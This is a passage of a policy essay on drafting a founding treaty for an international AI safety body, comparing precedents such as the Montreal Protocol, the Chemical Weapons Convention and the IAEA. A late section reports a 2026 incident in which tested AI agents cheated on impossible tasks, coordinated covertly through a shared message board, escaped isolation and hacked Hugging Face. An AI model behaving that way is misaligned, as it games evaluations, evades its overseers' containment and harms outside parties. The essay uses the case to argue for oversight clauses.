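Governments can pursue both routes. An existing body could host scientific assessment and incident reports while states negotiate a treaty with stronger powers elsewhere.

In 1988 the UN's existing weather and environment bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which published its first assessment in 1990. That December the General Assembly started treaty negotiations under its own authority rather than leaving them to those two bodies. States signed the climate convention in June 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994, little more than three years after the Assembly authorized the talks. The convention contained few hard obligations, which helps explain the speed.

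Maas and Villalobos report the objection to copying this model that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, while the science of AI risk is much younger and more contested. Researchers also have less access to data because companies hold much of it. These differences are a reason to start the scientific and reporting work early, but they make a three-year treaty less likely.

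For AI, the UN's Scientific Panel could assess the evidence and the OECD could keep collecting incidents and company reports. Members of the safety institute network could develop test methods, and the General Assembly could open negotiations. China's absence from the OECD and the network would be a serious gap. Its government or institutes would need a way to contribute data and check methods, or Chinese negotiators could dismiss the evidence as their rivals' work.

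The host might come to treat the whole field as its own. If an agency collected incident reports for five years and nobody objected, its lawyers could cite that practice as proof of its legal competence, and its officials would have staff and budgets to protect. Liu's study of hiring gives some reason to expect this, as does the preference for existing mandates in the UN white paper that UNESCO and the ITU led. Governments that never wanted a treaty could also use the excuse that an organization was already dealing with the problem.

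States can take work away from a host, but the process is slow. The WHO started a global AIDS program in 1987. As other agencies built competing programs and donors grew dissatisfied, governments moved the lead to a new joint body, UNAIDS, which began work in 1996. Such a transfer would be easier if the host had a fixed term, or if the original decision stated that hosting gives it no wider authority. States should insist on both at the start.

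The mixed path is the most defensible choice on present evidence. It produces information that every other option needs, and it does not depend on early agreement between Washington and Beijing. But negotiations must begin, because without them the mixed path is no different from extending existing bodies.

### What would change a fair reader's mind?

Someone who prefers existing bodies should move toward supporting a treaty if a company hides a serious danger from a voluntary reporting system and its government does nothing. One such case would show that better coordination cannot solve the problem, because nobody had a right to the information. The OECD could provide a smaller test by trying to adopt a binding decision on AI evaluations. If its 38 fairly similar members cannot agree on one, its legal powers are less useful than they appear.

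A supporter of a new treaty should reconsider if the United States and China both refuse for several years even to discuss verification, or if researchers find no reliable way to check what a data center is training without exposing company secrets. A right of inspection would then be hard to win and of doubtful use. Reciprocal visits between American and Chinese laboratories, even a few experimental ones, would be strong evidence in favor of a treaty.

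A conflict between safety and profit would test informal coalitions. If institutes found a dangerous ability in one company's model and its main rivals agreed to hold back similar models until they had a remedy, voluntary cooperation would have achieved something close to a halt. The case for relying on promises would be very weak if the company released the model anyway and kept its place in the coalition.

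## What would the founding treaty of an AI safety body have to say?

The founding treaty of an AI safety body would have to grant explicitly the powers that courts are least likely to imply: to demand information, inspect laboratories and order a halt. It would also need a way to change technical rules without a new round of ratifications. Governments will find these clauses the hardest to accept, so the drafters must decide what limits to offer in return.

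One of the most detailed public drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has 15 articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that believes AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. The treaty would ban large training runs worldwide. Few governments want that, but drafters of a milder treaty could still use many of its mechanisms.

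### The purpose clause

A purpose clause can state a general aim such as safe and beneficial AI, forbid one outcome, or name a class of harm. A general aim attracts signatures because nobody opposes it. But almost any activity would serve it, so members could never be sure what they had agreed to.

The first article of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty forbids one outcome, the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits is aimed at building superintelligence. The definition leaves out weaker models that could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

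Naming a class of harm avoids both problems. In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), states aimed to protect health and the environment from activities that modify the ozone layer. An AI treaty could similarly aim "to prevent AI from causing death or destruction on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control". The list of functions should also include the word "prevent", because the WHO's argument about prevention failed in 1996 when no listed function supported it.

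### Powers to demand information, inspect and order a halt

The treaty's clause on information can invite reports, require states to supply them, or let the body question companies directly. The best precedent for a duty to report accidents followed the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, and Sweden learned of the radiation from its own instruments. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country that a nuclear accident could harm. It took effect that October.

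Scher and colleagues would also require a state to report any training run above 10²² computing operations before it starts, and to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the code and data. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations.

These limits depend on a rule that any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but would find it impractical to break the ban.

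The treaty could let inspectors visit by invitation, visit declared sites routinely, or visit any suspected site. It should grant the last two powers from the start, so that the body doesn't later need a separate agreement to widen its access, as the IAEA did with its Additional Protocol.

A halt clause can allow a recommendation, a temporary order or a permanent ban. The Law of the Sea Convention offers a precedent for temporary orders, since it lets the council of the International Seabed Authority suspend a mining operation to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the authority's exploration rules, its secretary-general can act for up to 90 days before the council decides. The power is largely untested, because the authority has so far supervised exploration rather than commercial mining.

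Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" until the body considers it safe to continue. Both the trigger and the duration are too vague for a treaty that governments would have to defend at home. A better clause would list the triggers, such as an AI's escape from a test environment, in an annex and end the pause after 30 days unless the members' council renews it. The time limit would keep an emergency measure from becoming a permanent ban without a vote.

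### Incidental powers and their outer limit

If the treaty does not mention unwritten powers, judges will have to decide later which powers are "essential". The drafters could instead copy the Seabed Authority's clause, which allows only those incidental powers that are necessary to exercise the express ones. They could also add a procedure for filling gaps by unanimous vote, like the EU's, but this would be of little use in a body with many members.

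The narrow clause, with an explicit outer limit, is the better choice. It could allow "other measures necessary for exercising the powers in this treaty", but add that no such measure may impose a duty on a state or company, authorize entry to premises or extend a halt. The staff could then build a secure laboratory, hire specialists or bring a claim for an injured inspector without an amendment, but could not make voluntary reports compulsory.

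### Security work, unreleased systems and private developers

Drafters can exclude national security activities from the treaty, as the Council of Europe's convention largely does, let each state claim a national security exemption when it wishes, or cover these activities and adapt the inspections. Under either of the first two options, a government could shield a dangerous project by moving it to a defense ministry. Scher and colleagues include military and intelligence data centers, but allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at those sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers military sites.

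Fewer states would sign a treaty that covered all AI, including military uses. A reasonable compromise would exclude weapons and military operations but cover the training of general-purpose models, whoever owns them. A state that refused inspectors access to part of a site would have to address their concern in some other way, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

The treaty needs only one sentence to cover unreleased systems. It should apply to training, testing and internal use "whether or not anyone outside the developer can use the system". This would avoid the argument over the Council of Europe's phrase "made available for use".

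The treaty must also require governments to regulate companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member has to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids, make violations a crime, and set up a national authority. Scher and colleagues cite the law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to carry out these obligations.

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a mining company must adopt laws and supervise the company, and that a contract with the company is not enough. The judges applied the same standard to rich and poor states, partly to stop companies from registering in countries with weak rules. AI developers could also move to such countries, so an AI treaty should expressly hold every state to this standard.

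### Changing the rules without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol has one of the strongest procedures among existing treaties for updating technical rules. Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

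The two-thirds vote must also include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. If 120 developing countries and 40 others voted, the developing countries could supply the 107 votes needed for two thirds, but they would also need 21 of the other 40. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment program, introduced this requirement in place of one for votes from parties that accounted for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals.

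The parties have used the procedure repeatedly. They adopted one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and it entered into force for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In 2007 they rewrote the limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal* (2007) records.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Companies replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties adopted an amendment to control these substitutes in 2016, but the United States didn't ratify it until 2022. An AI treaty that copied this division could tighten an agreed limit quickly, but would need new consent to regulate a new kind of activity.

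The International Maritime Organization (IMO), formerly IMCO, relies on tacit acceptance, in which a state's silence counts as consent. States adopted amendments to their 1960 convention on safety at sea six times, but each amendment needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties. This took so long that states wrote a new convention in 1974. Under it, a committee open to all parties adopts technical amendments by a two-thirds vote. An amendment takes effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment.

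| Procedure | Who decides | Can a state escape? | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote with both majorities | Only by leaving | About six to eight months |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Two thirds of the parties voting in the committee | Yes, by objecting in time | Normally at least 18 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes | The executive council recommends, and no member objects within 90 days | No, but one objection sends the change to a full vote | About nine months |
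| Emergency change in Scher and colleagues' draft | The director-general of the technical body | No, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it | Immediate |

None of the working procedures is fast enough for AI, where rules may need to change within weeks. After the September 2001 attacks, IMO members took until December 2002 to adopt security rules for ships and ports, which took effect only in July 2004. The best solution would combine an emergency order with a Montreal-style vote. The director-general could tighten a limit for 30 days, and the members would then confirm the change or let it lapse. The treaty should prevent the director-general from reissuing the same order without a vote, and from using the procedure to loosen a limit.

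The voting rule would be harder to transfer. If an AI treaty divided its members into states with leading developers and all others, the first group might contain only the United States and China. A majority of that group would require both countries, so each would have a veto. Weighting votes by computing power, as the IMO does with tonnage, would suit China even less. Most of that computing power is in the United States, so a threshold of half would give the United States a veto and China none. A larger first group, including states that make advanced chips or host large data centers, would remove both vetoes, but the two countries might then refuse to join.

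### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The requesting state names the site and explains its concern. The 41-member executive council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the accused state has no right to refuse it.

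The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may negotiate over the boundary of the site and what they see inside, under a procedure called managed access. The state can cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to rooms that the inspectors choose at random. But it must let them inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours.

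Scher and colleagues say they modeled their procedure on the convention's, but they reversed its most important feature. Under the convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless a large majority stops it. In their draft, it needs approval by consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The convention's rule is much stronger. A drafter who has to compromise could require a simple majority to stop an inspection, as long as the accused state has no vote.

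The timing of inspections also needs to change for AI, because a company can delete a model or its test records in minutes, whereas a chemical plant may retain traces of a banned substance for weeks. Scher and colleagues require access within 24 hours and let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but those searches would not stop anyone from sending files out over a network. The treaty should therefore require the state to preserve all models, logs and backups at the site from the moment it receives notice, and should treat deletion as a separate violation.

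No member used the convention's challenge inspection procedure in its first 25 years. Supporters can argue that the threat alone deters cheating, but governments may also have been reluctant to accuse another state and risk finding nothing or provoking a retaliatory request. This record doesn't show how well a contested inspection would work, so an AI treaty should rely mainly on routine visits and keep challenge inspections in reserve.

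### Safeguards against mandate creep

A list of excluded subjects would reassure governments that fear a general AI regulator. The EU treaties contain such a list for social policy, which excludes pay, the right of association, strikes and lockouts from the EU's powers. In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied the pay exclusion to a directive on minimum wages, striking out two provisions that interfered directly with pay and upholding the rest. An AI treaty could exclude employment, copyright, political speech and consumer protection. It should stop the body from regulating AI for those purposes, but should not exempt the AI systems used in those areas. Otherwise, a company could argue that a dangerous model is exempt because it also writes political speeches.

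The treaty would also need to say who decides whether the body has exceeded its listed powers. Scher and colleagues leave disputes to their two-member council, which decides by consensus, so each country could block a finding against itself. The Seabed Disputes Chamber is a better model. States can ask it whether the Seabed Authority has exceeded its powers, and mining companies can bring certain disputes too. The chamber may not substitute its own judgment for the authority's on technical matters. It is also fairly quick, and gave its 2011 advice within nine months, but judges reviewing an order to halt AI work would have to decide within days. The order should stay in force until they do.

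Periodic renewal would make members reconsider the strongest powers, but a treaty with a fixed term can lapse. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, had a ten-year term, allowed one extension of up to five years, and ended in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was safer because, after 25 years, its parties had to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty could require members to vote on its inspection and halt powers every eight years, and extend those powers for one year at a time if members cannot agree.

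Members can use the budget to control what the staff do between those votes. The treaty could require each program to name the article that authorizes it, and forbid earmarked donations for inspections so that no government can pay to have a rival examined. Scher and colleagues propose that only the council's members fund the regular budget, which would give Washington and Beijing control but let either one stop the work by withholding money. IMO members pay mainly by fleet size. An AI body could similarly charge by computing capacity and keep a reserve for inspections.

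Voting rules should become stricter as decisions become more intrusive. A simple majority might be enough to approve a study, while imposing a new duty on members should require two thirds of the vote and a majority in each group. Imposing a temporary halt in an emergency should require fewer votes than renewing it. *International AI Institutions* lists voting rules and how to update mandates among the open questions for new AI bodies.

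### The trade-off between narrow and broad texts

The treaty has to be broad enough to cover new AI methods, but not so broad that it deters states from ratifying it. A treaty that covered only training above a fixed amount of computing power would soon miss dangerous systems, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they would also restrict research. Their definition of AI is very broad, however, and they acknowledge that it needs refining to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers.

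A broad treaty can keep a major state from joining, as happened with the Law of the Sea Convention. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. He objected, among other things, to the compulsory transfer of private technology and to amendments that could bind the United States without its approval. A 1994 agreement resolved most of these objections, but the Senate has not approved the convention.

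The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the problem by combining a broad prohibition with narrow lists. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but requires declarations and routine inspections only for listed chemicals and certain production plants. The general ban covered the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, even though the novichok nerve agent used there was not on the lists. Members added novichoks in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

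An AI treaty could take the same approach by combining a broad duty to prevent catastrophic harm with precise powers and an adjustable list of the systems that inspectors may examine. The trade-off would remain, because a government that distrusts the body will also distrust its power to change the list. But that government could see in advance which parts of the treaty might change and how many votes a change would need.

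### Three designs compared

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead starts with national regulation and adds an international agency to monitor it, backed by a separate agreement on chips. The Völkerrechtsblog proposal uses a framework convention, with protocols added later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development two years before Scher and colleagues did.

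| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Völkerrechtsblog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the creation of superintelligence | Promote research and shared benefits, and monitor safeguards | Harmonize safety standards, monitor compliance and transfer technology |
| Information | States report large training runs in advance and update a register of chips every 90 days | Companies report large runs and data centers to their governments | The new body operates systems for reporting incidents |
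| Inspection | Continuous monitoring of large chip clusters, plus challenge inspections | Audits and inspections of data centers, after trials | A facility evaluates advanced models under its own protocol |
| Halt | The technical body can pause a run, and the largest runs are illegal | Governments stop runs that break national standards | Binding standards for high-risk uses |
| Changing the rules | The council can amend the whole treaty by consensus | Each part grows in phases | Members add protocols as they reach agreement |
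| States that stay out | No AI chips, and possibly military action | No advanced chips | No direct penalty, but members share technology and computing |

Scher and colleagues' amendment clause is the boldest in the table because it would let the United States and China together rewrite the treaty for every other member. A state would consent to this by joining, but it is hard to see why India or France would join. The clause would make amendments faster, and it gives the power to amend to the two states that would have to give up the most.

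Belfield's design is easier to ratify because each government would regulate its own companies and the agency would certify the results, much as the OECD evaluates national inspectors of chemical laboratories. But a government could protect a favored company. Belfield assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power, and accepts that the case for the design would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that.

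The Völkerrechtsblog design offers the most to developing countries, through a technology fund that advanced members would finance. It could meet the same resistance in Washington as the Law of the Sea Convention did. Leaving detail to later protocols makes the first treaty easier to sign, but a state could join that treaty and never accept inspections.

### A break-in across a border

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

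The test asked each agent to hack a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate used this message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. In a shorter article with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and only about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

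Both companies are American. Suppose instead that the developer is in State A, the victim is in State B, and both states have joined a treaty with the clauses proposed here.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | Clause it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May | Coverage of unreleased systems, and a duty on State A to make developers log incidents |
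| The test | On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents | Containment standards in a technical annex, which State A enforces |
| The attack | It began on 11 July and wound down on 12 July | None could have worked in time |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | A duty on State A to notify State B and the body |
| Continuing danger | The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July | A temporary halt |
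| Investigation | Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August | Inspection, preservation of evidence and managed access |
| Lessons | The investigators published their report on 26 August | Adjustment of the technical annex |

State A might first object that the treaty does not cover the incident, since nobody died and a break-in at one company is not a catastrophe. A similar argument defeated the WHO, and a purpose clause that mentioned only large-scale harm would allow it here. The treaty should therefore say that the body's functions include investigating any event in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, whatever the damage. A treaty that regulated only training runs would also miss this incident, because the agents attacked during a test.

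Notification would have made the clearest difference. According to the dates in the blog post *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), OpenAI's announcement came five days after the victim's. A company in State B may know that someone has broken in without knowing who. State A's duty to notify should therefore begin when the developer has reason to suspect its own system, with a deadline of about 24 hours. To meet that deadline, State A would need a law requiring the developer to tell it sooner.

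A halt order would have come too late to stop the attack, which was largely over within two days. Afterwards, it could have kept the developer from running the same model again before fixing its containment. OpenAI says it deactivated the model. But the investigators could not query it, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. An inspection clause should require the developer to preserve the model and let inspectors run it in isolation.

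OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. It set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. Its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and its plans to prevent another one were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings and write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also praise the company for inviting them back twice and sharing more data. But they acknowledge that while drafting they kept in mind that the investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, a concern that inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have.

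METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggested that the law should require companies to accept such investigations once an incident reaches a certain severity.

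Aviation offers a precedent. Under the rules of the UN's aviation agency, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, and the country that built the aircraft may send representatives. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. For AI, most of the evidence would be with the developer in State A rather than at the scene in State B. The treaty should therefore have the international body lead the investigation and let State B send an observer. Under managed access, the inspectors would read the full records but State B would receive only the findings. This would protect the developer's secrets from State B, which might have rival companies.

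### What if the leading AI states stay out?

A treaty cannot give inspectors access to an American or Chinese laboratory unless that laboratory's government has ratified it. The objection that a treaty is useless without the leading AI states is therefore mostly right about inspections and orders to halt work. It is weaker for other functions, and drafters can reduce the incentive to stay out.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with states outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Belfield would apply the same idea to advanced AI chips, which a state could import only if the agency had certified its national rules. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, so a ban would be hard to evade. Scher and colleagues would also deny AI chips and the machines that make them to states outside the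 treaty.

This pressure would work on most countries but much less well on the United States and China, the two that matter most. American companies design most AI chips, and China has a growing chip industry. A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory cut off both, since a single Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But these governments depend on the United States for their security and are very unlikely to try.

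Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further and authorizes sabotage and military strikes against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence. A treaty cannot take away a non-member's protection under the UN Charter. The draft relies on the Charter's right of self-defense, but the Charter's clause refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject the use of force against a threat that is still developing. It would also be far too dangerous to use the draft's authorization against a nuclear power.

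The entry-into-force clause needs particular care. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This assured the first members that they would not bear the costs alone. If an AI treaty applied the same formula to computing power, the United States, with about 75 percent of the world's total, could prevent the treaty from ever taking effect. It would be better for the duties to report incidents to begin after a modest number of ratifications, and for the costly limits on training to begin only once the United States and China have both joined.

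States can also accept part of a treaty system without joining it. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI treaty could likewise let a non-member accept a single protocol.

A protocol on notifying other countries of serious incidents would be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to accept. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined the convention on nuclear accidents within about two years of its adoption. The convention let governments make their own decisions about their reactors and required them only to warn other countries of accidents.
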